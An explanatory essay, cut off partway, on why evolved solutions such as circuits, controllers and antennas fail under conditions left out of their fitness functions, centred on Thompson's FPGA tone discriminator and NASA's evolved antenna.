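# Why evolved solutions can fail under conditions their fitness function left out

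## What a fitness function selects for and what it leaves open

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search modelled on natural selection. It scores a set of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and makes altered copies of them. It then scores the copies and repeats the process, often for thousands of rounds. Engineers use evolutionary algorithms to design circuits, antennas, robot controllers and programs, usually when a good solution is easy to test but hard to work out by hand.

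A fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's test results into a score. That score determines which candidates survive, so anything the tests leave out has no effect on selection. A solution can therefore score perfectly and still fail in use under an untested condition. Whether it does fail is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

### The evolutionary loop

*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) illustrates the loop with three-bit candidates. The target is the string 111, and a candidate's score is the number of positions where it matches the target. The search begins with a population of three random strings, 010, 101 and 000, which score 1, 2 and 0.

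Selection then picks parents. Under one common scheme, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so 101 has twice the chance of 010, and 000 has none. Recombination and mutation then introduce variation. Recombination cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the tails. For example, cutting 010 and 101 after the first bit gives 001 and 110. Mutation flips occasional bits at random. Flipping the last bit of 110 gives 111, which has the full score of 3. The children form the next generation, and the process repeats until a candidate reaches the goal or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

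In real applications, the string can represent something like a robot's controller. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, gives the example of a legged robot. Each candidate controller's fitness is the distance the robot walks before it falls. The evaluator is the software, simulator or apparatus that runs such trials and computes the score.

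The population can also be a single candidate, as in the minimal version that theorists often study. The search makes one mutated copy and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. Selection therefore does not distinguish between two candidates with the same test results, however differently they behave under conditions the tests leave out.

### Mean and worst-case fitness

A test condition is one setting under which the evaluator scores a candidate: an input, a temperature, a starting position. Write f(s,c) for the score of candidate s under condition c. Given N conditions c₁ to c_N, there are two obvious ways to boil the scores down to one number:

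mean fitness of s = ( f(s,c₁) + f(s,c₂) + … + f(s,c_N) ) / N

worst-case fitness of s = the smallest of f(s,c₁), f(s,c₂), …, f(s,c_N)

Mean and worst-case scores can disagree about which candidate is better. Suppose candidate A scores 10, 10, 10 and 0 under four conditions, and candidate B scores 7 under all four. A has a mean of 7.5 and a minimum of 0, while B has a mean and minimum of 7. A search that maximises the mean keeps A, and one that maximises the worst case keeps B. A is the better choice if the zero represents a slow afternoon in a warehouse, but B is better if it represents a failed landing in a crosswind.

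Jin and Branke's (2005) survey, *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, reports that most research on robust solutions has optimized the mean score. The usual method is to draw a sample of possible disturbances, score the candidate under each, and average the scores. The survey also reports the standard objection that good and bad deviations cancel, so a candidate whose scores vary widely can have the same mean as a steady one. Some researchers therefore treat the spread of the scores as a second objective alongside the mean. In the example, the standard deviation is about 4.3 for A and zero for B. Steadier candidates usually sacrifice some performance, and here B scores three points lower than A in each of three conditions and seven points higher in the fourth.

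Both measures cover only the N conditions in the evaluator. If B scores 0 under a fifth condition that occurs in use but in no test, its mean and minimum during evolution are still 7. Switching from the mean to the worst case protects against bad results in tested conditions, but not in omitted ones.

### A thousand tests out of 1,024

A small example shows how much an omission can leave undetermined. A function with ten yes/no inputs and one yes/no output has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible input combinations. Suppose the evaluator tests each candidate on 1,000 of them, awarding a point for each right answer, and the search finds a candidate that scores all 1,000 points.

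That leaves 24 untested combinations, on which the candidate can answer yes or no without affecting its score. So 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different functions get the perfect score of 1,000 points, and only one of them is right on all 24. If the search picked one of these functions at random, with each equally likely, that function would get 12 of the 24 right on average.

How much this matters depends on which 24 cases were left untested. Even the worst function in the set is right on 1,000 of 1,024 combinations, or 97.7 per cent, and if the untested combinations are no more frequent or important than the others, users may never notice the errors. But test conditions are seldom chosen at random. If engineers skipped the cases in which a sensor has failed because they were awkward to set up, the function is no better than chance whenever a sensor fails.

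Ten inputs is also very few. With twenty, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and the same thousand tests cover less than 0.1% of them. The number of combinations doubles with every added input, and Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026) point out in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* that practitioners with large problems therefore score candidates on a sample. A separate calculation gives the number of passed tests needed to put a numerical limit on the remaining error.

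### Three routes to fragility

The counting argument applies when untested behaviour is left to chance. A mutation that spoils an untested answer doesn't lower the candidate's score, so a search that accepts equal scores will accept it as readily as a mutation that repairs the answer. Some candidates will still handle the omitted condition by luck.

An untested ability is more likely to be lost when it lowers the fitness score. Suppose a circuit earns one point for each test it passes and loses a tenth of a point for each gate it uses. If ten of its gates handle a failed sensor but no test includes one, a mutant without those gates passes the same tests and scores one point higher. Selection therefore removes the ability, and a longer or better search will do so more reliably.

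Birds whose nests other species lay eggs in offer a partial parallel. *Co-evolutionary Design* (Bullock, 1995), a paper on the evolution of robots, cites experiments on how well such birds tell foreign eggs from their own. Species that are routinely parasitized do this well, species outside the parasites' normal range do it less well, and species with no such parasites barely do it at all. This fits the idea that the ability lasts only where something tests it. It doesn't establish that telling eggs apart has drawbacks for the bird, or that the unexposed species once had the ability and lost it.

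A candidate can also come to depend on a regularity that happens to hold in every test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks were supposed to learn, within their own lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reshuffled the edible and poisonous objects every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. They then found high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison had always been presented alternately, so a network that reversed its last outcome could alternate between eating and refusing and be right every time, whichever objects were edible. Randomising the order solved the problem.

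Even a million more trials in alternating order would not have exposed those networks' dependence on that order, because they would have succeeded at every one. An evaluator can expose this sort of dependence only by breaking the regularity, which requires either noticing it first or randomising everything that can be randomised.

Randomising is not always enough either. In another case from the same collection, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving faster replication. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria gave the test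 environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, which helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the population itself.

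### Clever Hans

Bullock's example of a fragile solution is Clever Hans, a horse that answered simple sums by tapping his foot. Instead of doing arithmetic, Hans tapped until his trainer gave a slight, unintentional signal. The trainer always gave it at the correct count, so Hans always got the answer right, but he lost this ability when he couldn't see the trainer.

Bullock calls a solution fragile when trivial changes that ought not to matter for the problem destroy its performance. Hans's performance depended on where the trainer stood, which has nothing to do with addition, but he coped perfectly well with many other changes, such as different weather or different clothes on the trainer. Bullock concludes that fragility is "subjective, and a matter of degree". Similarly, calling a solution robust means little without specifying the range of conditions in which it still works.

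Fragility is also relative to a task that someone has fixed beforehand. Bullock imagines a bridge that has evolved to span one particular river and carry that river's traffic, and that would fail anywhere else. Bullock grants that this fragile solution may be perfectly acceptable to an engineer who wants only that bridge and doesn't mean to extrapolate from it. But someone who studies the bridge to learn how to build bridges cannot tell the features that make it a good bridge from the features that suit it to that one river.

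A critic can always think of some change that breaks a design, so calling the design fragile is a fair criticism only if its job includes coping with that change. The owner of the horse Clever Hans claimed that Hans could do arithmetic, which Hans should have been able to do with a screen between him and his trainer. If the owner had claimed only that Hans could read his trainer's visual cues, the screen would have been an unfair test.

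Bullock also warns against crediting evolution itself with the robustness of living things. Most organisms are robust because their ancestors had to reproduce in varied and hostile conditions. Where selection pressure was narrow, natural evolution has produced specialists as brittle as Hans. He proposes that engineers let the tests evolve along with the solutions.

### Why evolved solutions often generalise anyway

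An evolved function can generalise, meaning behave correctly on conditions that played no part in selection, but nothing guarantees that it will. If a search drew evenly from all 16,777,216 perfect scorers, the function it found would be right on untested cases only by luck. No real search draws evenly, because it builds candidates from particular parts and reaches some functions far more easily than others.

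Mambrini and Oliveto (2016), in *On the Analysis of Simple Genetic Programming for Evolving Boolean Functions*, prove results on both sides of this for the minimal one-candidate search. In one problem the target is AND, which is true only when every input is true, and the search can build expressions only by joining inputs with AND. With ten inputs, it can express 1,023 different functions, one for each non-empty choice of inputs, out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. An expression that uses v of the ten inputs is wrong on 2¹⁰⁻ᵛ − 1 cases, which is 511 for one input, 31 for five and none for ten. Each new input therefore reduces the errors across the whole truth table, whether or not the tests include the cases it corrects.

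A random sample of tests then helps the search considerably, but the search stops improving once its solution passes every test in the sample, typically before it has collected every input. Mambrini and Oliveto show that with s tests the error rate stays at roughly 1/s or above, so an error rate below 1 per cent requires more than about 100 tests, and even that many may not be enough.

In their other problem, the target is XOR, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true, and the search may join inputs only with XOR. An expression that lacks even one input is wrong on exactly half of all cases, so one with nine of the ten inputs is no closer to the target than one with a single input. With very few tests (no more than the natural logarithm of the number of inputs, or six tests for a thousand inputs), the search finds an expression with a perfect score, but that expression is almost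 certainly right on only half of all cases. With many more tests, the search almost never reaches a perfect score in any reasonable time, and its candidate is again right on half of all cases. Both problems use the same loop, but they differ in how much can be inferred about other cases from a right answer on one.

Dang and colleagues evolved networks of logic gates to compute AND on up to 50 inputs. At 50 inputs, the evaluator used 162 random cases out of about 10¹⁵. They tested the finished circuit on a held-out random sample of the same size, not used in the search, and the error was low. They omitted the corresponding analysis for XOR because the best one can hope for there is a random guess.

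The good result for AND needs a caveat, because with 50 inputs the right answer is no in every case except one. The 162 random cases will almost certainly all have the answer no, so a circuit that always output no would pass the held-out test without error. Averages over random cases can hide failures in the cases that matter. For example, a ten-input AND might serve as a safety interlock that lets a press start only when ten guards are shut. An evolved circuit that uses only five of the inputs would be right in 97 per cent of all cases, but each of its 31 errors would start the press with a guard open.

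Outside these tidy functions, how well a solution generalises seems to depend a good deal on how closely its use resembles the tests. *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules* (2026) studies rules that assign incoming jobs to machines in a workshop. The evolved rules did well on new workloads that resembled the training ones in characteristics such as the number of machines, how busy they were, or how tight the due dates were. They did markedly worse when those characteristics changed. Size was a partial exception, since rules evolved on large workloads also worked on smaller ones. The search procedure matters too. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), two program-evolving systems both raised their public score on the same contest problem, but on held-out tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

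### Changed conditions and changed candidates

The word "robust" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. So far, the candidate s has stayed fixed while the conditions c varied, but the candidate can also vary under fixed conditions. Jin and Branke distinguish changes to the environment from changes to the design itself, such as those within manufacturing tolerances, since no factory reproduces a design exactly.

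Mutation and recombination alter programs as they evolve. Piszcz and Soule (2006), in *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, call a program genetically robust when changes to its code have relatively little effect on its score. They describe fitness as a landscape with high, narrow peaks and lower, broad ones. Most mutated offspring of a program on a narrow peak score lower than their parent. A program on a broad peak has a lower score, but its descendants may survive longer because its offspring score about as well as it does.

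To see whether this happens in practice, Piszcz and Soule ran a search for a formula for the sine function and planted two formulas with perfect scores in the early population. One, 2 tan(x/2) / (tan²(x/2) + 1), had 15 elements. The other had 36 elements and was the six-term series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − … − x¹¹/11!. The search ran for 5,000 generations. In one of the two runs they print in detail, other programs held the top places by generation 5 and all of the top ten by generation 10, and ever larger programs then took over. In the other run, the planted formulas held the first two places to the end. Piszcz and Soule consider the larger programs more robust because much of the extra code does little and can absorb damage. This is plausible, but they infer it from the programs' size.

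Piszcz and Soule mention a hypothesis from biology that robustness to mutation arises as a side effect of selection for robustness to the environment. Their experiments do not test it, and the formulas they planted show that a solution can have one kind of robustness without the other. The tangent formula equals the sine at every x for which the tangent exists, so it stays accurate on almost any new input, but replacing its 2s with 3s makes it wrong. The series, which Piszcz and Soule judge less prone to harmful mutations, is very accurate near zero, but at x = 10 it gives about −1,057, where the sine is −0.54.

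## A circuit evolved on one chip at one range of temperatures

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that users can rewire by loading a string of bits into its memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first search to evolve such a string directly on the chip, which Adrian Thompson ran at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto a real FPGA, fed tones into it and measured the output. The search found a circuit that did its task perfectly and, in Thompson's view, used much less silicon than a human designer would need. But Thompson tested every candidate in the same corner of the same chip, at the ordinary temperatures of one laboratory.

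### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. A square wave alternates between high and low, so the 1 kHz wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time and the 10 kHz wave for 50. The output had to go to 5 volts as soon as one wave arrived and to 0 volts as soon as the other did.

A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting ticks while the input was high. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. The search could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 array of cells, each of which computes a simple logical function of signals from its neighbours. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to cross a cell, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond. The circuit would have to send signals round in loops to distinguish 50 microseconds from 500, and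 many people thought this was impossible.

The settings of the 100 cells took up 1,800 bits, allowing 2¹⁸⁰⁰ different circuits, a number with 542 digits. The search started from 50 random bit strings. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by recombination and mutation, favouring higher-ranked parents and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each evaluation took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations required about 250,000 evaluations and two weeks of non-stop testing. This fits the two to three weeks Thompson gives for the whole experiment.

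### The fitness formula

The evaluator played ten half-second tones into each candidate, five at each frequency, with no gaps between them. It shuffled the order every time, so a circuit could not score well just by alternating its output, as the networks in the food-and-poison experiment had done. An analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each tone.

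Write i_t for the integrator's reading at the end of tone t, S₁ for the set of five 1 kHz tones, and S₁₀ for the set of five 10 kHz tones. Thompson's fitness function is then:

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i_t over S₁) − k₂ × (sum of i_t over S₁₀) |

A circuit scores higher the more its average output voltage differs between the two tones. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so it doesn't matter which tone produces the higher output.

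Thompson set the constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 so that a useless circuit that copies its input to its output would score zero. The output of such a circuit is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero without any correction. But the constants imply that the integrator read about 0.7 per cent higher for a copied 1 kHz wave than for a copied 10 kHz wave. Because of this flaw in the apparatus, copying scored slightly above zero without the correction, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this.

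The formula gives partial credit. Suppose the scaled reading for one tone is 2 if the output stays high, 0 if it stays low, and 1 if it copies the input. A circuit whose output is always high scores (10 − 10)/10 = 0, and one whose output is always low also scores 0. A circuit whose output stays high for the 1 kHz tone but copies the 10 kHz tone scores (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5, and a perfect circuit scores 1. In earlier experiments, Thompson recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, and he attributes the later success to a measure that rewarded very small improvements.

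The score depends on averages over time, so brief errors lower it very little. If the output drops out for a tenth of a millisecond during a half-second tone, the reading changes by 0.02 per cent.

### Five thousand generations

The best of the 50 random circuits gave a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held its output almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. Later circuits instead produced strange waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. Another thousand generations brought no visible change.

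The waveforms look absurd because digital designers treat a logic gate as a switch that is either fully on or fully off. A real gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification, and it passes through intermediate voltages whenever it switches. Designers follow timing rules that give each gate time to settle before its output is used. As Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a survey of the field, manufacturers guarantee that a design that follows these rules will behave the same across a range of chips and operating conditions. Thompson's search did not have to follow the rules, so it could use everything the transistors did, including behavior that varied between chips or with temperature.

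### Untested frequencies and temperatures

The finished circuit worked well at frequencies not used during its evolution. With the chip's case at 31.2°C, Thompson measured the response to frequencies from 0.625 to 31.25 kHz. The output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. The test tones used during evolution were 10.416 kHz and 1.042 kHz, so the higher tone could fall by more than half, or the lower one rise by half, before the output wavered. Between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz the output pulsed between high and low, but no correct output was defined for that range.

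Temperature changes disrupted the circuit more. During evolution, the chip had stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that 10-degree range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0°C, the output for the higher tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts, and at 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone sometimes jumped briefly to 5 volts.

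Both faults arose because the circuit could measure time only by the natural behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays depend on temperature. Heat moved the boundaries between the two responses to higher frequencies, and cold moved them to lower ones. At 43.0°C, the boundary that had been at 4.5 kHz had risen above 10.4 kHz, so the higher test tone was no longer safely above it.

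These faults were small, since the output was right most of the time and averaging it would still have told the tones apart. They also appeared at 23.5°C, less than 3 degrees below the temperature range in which the circuit evolved. Thompson comments that nobody could reasonably have expected more of the circuit.

### Moving the circuit to new silicon

The original paper measured a milder effect from moving the circuit than popular accounts often claim. Those accounts say the circuit stopped working on another chip, or even on another part of the same chip, and Gordon and Bentley likewise describe the design as "not portable" in both respects.

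Thompson suspected that the circuit relied on peculiarities of its own corner of the chip, since no two pieces of silicon have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He loaded the final population of 50 circuits into a different 10 by 10 region of the same FPGA and scored them again. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, while another came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. Thompson then let evolution continue in the new region, and the population recovered perfect performance within 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing.

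With a 7 per cent loss, the average outputs for the two tones differed by roughly 4.65 volts instead of 5. How serious that is depends on the use. Thompson suggests that such a circuit might decode data sent down a telephone line as two alternating tones. In that use, even short errors could corrupt bits.

The circuit that did well in the new region had been in the population all along, but no test in the old region had rewarded its advantage. Gordon and Bentley report related work by Thompson's colleague Paul Layzell, who found that when a fault disables the best circuit in a population, another member sometimes still works. Such survivors could carry remnants of a quite different design that had once been the best. Keeping the whole population is therefore an easy precaution, although someone still has to test its members under the new condition to find one that works.

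Thompson also moved the newly evolved population back to the original region. The new best circuit lost fitness there, and again another member of the population performed perfectly. Each time, evolution had fitted the best circuit to the region where it evolved.

In later tests, the circuit also performed worse on a different, nominally identical FPGA, though it still partly worked.

### Cells that mattered without being connected

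To find the parts the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output and discarded the rest, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that fixed the output of a randomly chosen cell at 0 or 1 and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. Repeating this left 32 cells.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. When Thompson fixed one of these cells in the top-left corner, the output showed stray pulses or switched slightly late. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used that cell's result. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

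The search for necessary cells also shows how a noisy measurement can hide small losses. Fixing any one of several cells in the top-left corner lowered the score too little for the program to detect, even though its tests were longer than those used during evolution. Once the program had fixed all of them, the damage was obvious. Thompson had to check these cells himself by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

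In a much deeper analysis published in 1999, Thompson and Layzell found that most of the circuit comes to rest whenever the input is high. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 regardless of its other input, and a cascade of such gates interrupts the main feedback loops within 20 nanoseconds. The remaining loop holds the output steady. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output has the right value for the length of the pulse that has just ended. So something in the chip had timed the pulse, which lasts either 50 or 500 microseconds, while the logic was at rest.

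The two researchers looked for hidden activity in the circuit. During a pulse, power consumption fell to its resting level, and the internal signals they routed to the chip's pins did not change. A detector they built to catch extremely short pulses found none. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate small chips reproduced the circuit's success. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

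They could explain how the rest of the circuit turned this small effect into a clean output, and what the unconnected cells contributed. Those cells lay on or next to the routes of signals whose timing was critical. Changing the delays on those routes in the simulation had much the same effect as holding the cells' outputs constant.

The circuit's earliest ancestor that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond, so the diagram alone could not explain the new ability. The mutations between them had changed such things as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

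### Faults too rare for a five-second test

Thompson and Layzell also raised a problem that neither a wider range of frequencies nor a steadier temperature would solve. Even a simple circuit with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, with no outside cause. If such a fault appears once an hour, a five-second evaluation has about one chance in 720 of catching it. Tests have to be short because there are many candidates to evaluate, so evolution can easily produce a circuit with this kind of fault.

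From their analysis, they concluded that long-term misbehaviour of this kind was highly unlikely in the tone discriminator. Every time the input goes high, the circuit's logic returns to the same resting state. At 1 kHz this happens a thousand times a second, so the logic has little opportunity to drift into a rare pattern over hours of use.

Unlike a passed test, this evidence rests on how the circuit works and covers periods that nobody sampled. But the return to rest cannot erase everything, because the circuit works only because some physical trace of the pulse's length survives it. The researchers never identified that trace. The argument also doesn't show that the circuit would keep working as the temperature changes or the circuit ages.

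The analysis also showed that the circuit responds correctly to the length of a single isolated pulse, even though every test during evolution had used continuous tones.

### The same experiment on modern chips

This line of research stalled when the manufacturer discontinued the type of FPGA Thompson had used. That manufacturer had published what the chip's configuration bits meant, but later manufacturers kept this information secret for their own chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) resumed the research in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, after other researchers had worked out the bit format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

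The first test measured how much supposedly identical chips differ. An oscillator designed by hand, consisting of a ring of cells around which a signal circulates, was loaded onto four chips at room temperature. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, so the fastest was almost 6 per cent faster than the slowest. A design that needs an exact delay will therefore need adjusting from chip to chip, whether a person or evolution produced it.

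Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator using 96 logic blocks and no clock. The evaluator counted the pulses in one second, n, and compared the count with the target frequency, f. A candidate scored 1/|f − n|, so its score rose steeply as it neared the target. The best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, which the one-second count did not measure. In later measurements, its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. The researchers suggest that the short count, the steep scoring and the finer structure of modern chips may explain the instability.

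This circuit gave no measurable output on two of three other chips of the same model. On the third, it produced a stronger signal at about 30 kHz, far from the evolved frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero, and the output returned to normal as the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7°C, the chip gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed to nearly its usual temperature.

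The popular story about Thompson's circuit is thus much closer to the truth for this oscillator. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiments used different tasks and chips, and the oscillator was already unsteady on the chip where it evolved. Whitley and colleagues also moved only their best circuit, whereas in Thompson's experiment the circuit that did best after the move had not been the best before it.

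A later paper, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, reports success in recreating the tone discriminator on the iCE40, after mapping the layout of Thompson's FPGA onto the new chip. Evolution can therefore solve the problem on more than one kind of chip. A particular circuit may still fail on another chip, since each search can settle on a circuit that suits the chip it ran on.

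### Scoring each circuit on several chips

Thompson proposed to make evolved circuits robust by testing them during evolution under the range of conditions they might be used in. He planned to score each candidate on about ten FPGAs of the same model, picked from separate manufacturing batches to be as different as possible. The chips would run at different supply voltages, and heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures. Since the chips could run their tests in parallel, evolution would take no longer than with a single chip.

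If each candidate is tested on ten chips, one that depends on a quirk of a single chip loses points on the other nine. A circuit that works perfectly on nine chips and fails completely on the tenth still scores 90 per cent if its fitness is the mean across the chips, but zero if its fitness is its lowest score on any chip.

Thompson carried out a version of the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he first drew up an "operational envelope", a list of the conditions that affected the old circuit and the range over which the new one had to tolerate them. The list covered temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, the chip's packaging, the electronics around it, the load on its output, and the circuit's position on the chip. He then evolved the final population from the tone experiment further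 on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of the envelope.

Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved in "four out of five cases". They do not explain whether a case is a chip or a run of the search. If it is a chip, the circuit still failed under one of the conditions it had evolved in. If it is a run, one search in five did not find a robust circuit. They also give no scores for chips that were not used in the evolution, which would be needed to show whether the circuits had become robust across the whole model or had adapted to five particular examples of it.

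Five chips cannot cover the full range of operating conditions. Even if each of the seven conditions had only two extremes, there would be 128 combinations, and five chips can test only five of them at a time. Thompson acknowledged this when he made the plan and warned that success was not certain.

Still, testing at the limits makes sense when a circuit's behaviour changes steadily with the condition. Heat and cold moved the original circuit's frequency boundaries in opposite directions. If a circuit of that kind works at both ends of a temperature range, it will probably work in between, so two tests can replace hundreds.

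Other problems have no such steady change. Gordon and Bentley contrast the envelope with experiments by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson, who tried to evolve a circuit to multiply two three-bit numbers from only some of its 64 possible inputs. No evolved circuit was right on all 64, even when the search used a new random selection of inputs every generation. A network of logic gates can't get the answer to 5 × 6 by interpolating between other products. Miller and Thomson did evolve some acceptable square-root circuits from incomplete tests, in cases where the missing tests concerned the least significant digits of the answer.

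### Adding a clock

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, again scored candidates across the operational envelope, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. Gordon and Bentley report that the evolved circuit used the clock, and that a digital simulation of it behaved exactly like the physical circuit. No simulation had matched the behaviour of the original tone discriminator.

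A clock gives the circuit an external measure of time. At 6 MHz, a 50-microsecond pulse lasts 300 ticks and a 500-microsecond pulse lasts 3,000, however warm the cells are. A circuit that used those ticks would not need an unexplained capacitance, and selection would favour it if every test included cold and hot chips. This is a plausible explanation for why the new circuit stayed within ordinary digital behaviour, although the fitness function did not require this. But Thompson and Layzell had changed both the range of conditions and the clock since the first experiment, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

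The circuit was still unlike any an engineer would design. In simulation, it produced many brief signals, which designers normally avoid. Thompson suggested that evolution can find circuits that are as reliable as digital logic but that human design rules would never lead to.

### Using simulation and hardware together

Circuits evolved in a simulator don't depend on any one chip, but they can depend on the simulator instead. Gordon and Bentley cite John Koza and colleagues, who evolved many analogue circuits in a standard simulator but could not build them because the simulator allowed unrealistically large currents. The simulation was also set to exactly 27°C, so it did not favour circuits that could tolerate other temperatures.

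One answer is to limit the search to circuits that behave the same in simulation and on the chip. A group at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory evolved logic for a chip that would wear out after about 10,000 reprogrammings, so they had to do most of their testing in simulation. They banned feedback loops so that the search could not produce circuits that relied on the precise timing of the simulated gates. This protects a circuit against differences that no test covers, but it also rules out some useful solutions, such as Thompson's 100-cell circuit, which needed loops to tell his two tones apart.

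Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem to Koza's. They evolved networks of transistors on real hardware, and the results worked there but not always in simulation. Their remedy, which they named mixtrinsic evolution, is to score some of the candidates in each generation on the hardware and the rest in the simulator. A candidate that exploits a peculiarity of one evaluator may score well for a generation, but its descendants will soon be tested on the other. If each candidate had an even chance of going to either evaluator, the chance that a lineage's next ten tests would all use the same evaluator as its first would be about one in a thousand.

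Mixing tests in simulation and in hardware favours circuits that work in both, which are also easier to analyse. But if the simulator assumes 27°C and the laboratory is at about that temperature, neither test shows how a circuit behaves at 60°C. Gordon and Bentley add that Stoica's group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in simulation and in hardware instead, to find effects that the simulator misses.

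### Evolving a new circuit when conditions change

These remedies all aim to produce a circuit that can cope with all later conditions, but another approach is to let the circuit fail and then evolve a new one. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this approach for spacecraft electronics, which may have to work below −220°C or above 470°C. Engineers usually protect such electronics by toughening each component. With evolvable hardware, the spacecraft would instead redesign its circuits in place, using whatever functions the components still had at the new temperature.

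In laboratory tests for NASA, researchers recovered the functions of various circuits on a programmable chip at temperatures up to 280°C. That is far hotter than anything Thompson's light bulb produced, but well below 470°C.

The approach needs a separate processor as well as a programmable chip. *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* describes a system in which this processor detects that a circuit has degraded, then resets the switches between components until the circuit produces the right output again. The processor has to survive the same conditions without degrading much, so part of the system still needs conventional protection.

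Re-evolving a circuit also requires a way to tell what the right output is, and the old circuit may be out of action while the search runs. Thompson's population needed only 100 generations to adapt to its new region, but at five seconds per evaluation that took hours. A spacecraft might not be able to go that long without a circuit it needed continuously. The new circuit can also be as closely fitted to present conditions as the old one was to past conditions, as Thompson saw when he moved his population back to its original region. A spacecraft that passes repeatedly between sunlight and shadow may have to store a circuit for each or evolve one that works in both.

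Re-evolution does not require engineers to foresee every condition, whereas the operational envelope protects a circuit only against the variations they included in it. But re-evolution leaves the spacecraft with a new circuit that no engineer has examined. For this reason, Gordon and Bentley report, Stoica and colleagues judged that critical control systems could not realistically evolve during a mission, and worked on sensors instead.

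## An evolved antenna that flew in space

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched three satellites on a 90-day mission called Space Technology 5. Each satellite carried two radio antennas, one designed by engineers using conventional methods and one produced by an evolutionary algorithm. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the evolved antennas as the first evolved hardware in space.

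The evolved antennas worked throughout the mission. But an earlier evolved design had a blind spot straight ahead, a direction its fitness function left out. The blind spot didn't matter until NASA changed the satellites' orbit.

### The antenna's requirements

An antenna sends more power in some directions than in others. Its gain in a given direction compares its signal there with that of an imaginary antenna that spreads the same power evenly. Gain here is in dBic, the decibel unit for circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. At 0 dBic the signal is as strong as the imaginary antenna's, at 3 dBic it is about twice as strong, and at −5 dBic it is about a third as strong.

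NASA first planned an orbit that would take the satellites about 35,000 km from Earth. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements for that orbit. The gain had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the zenith, the direction in which the antenna points straight out from the satellite.

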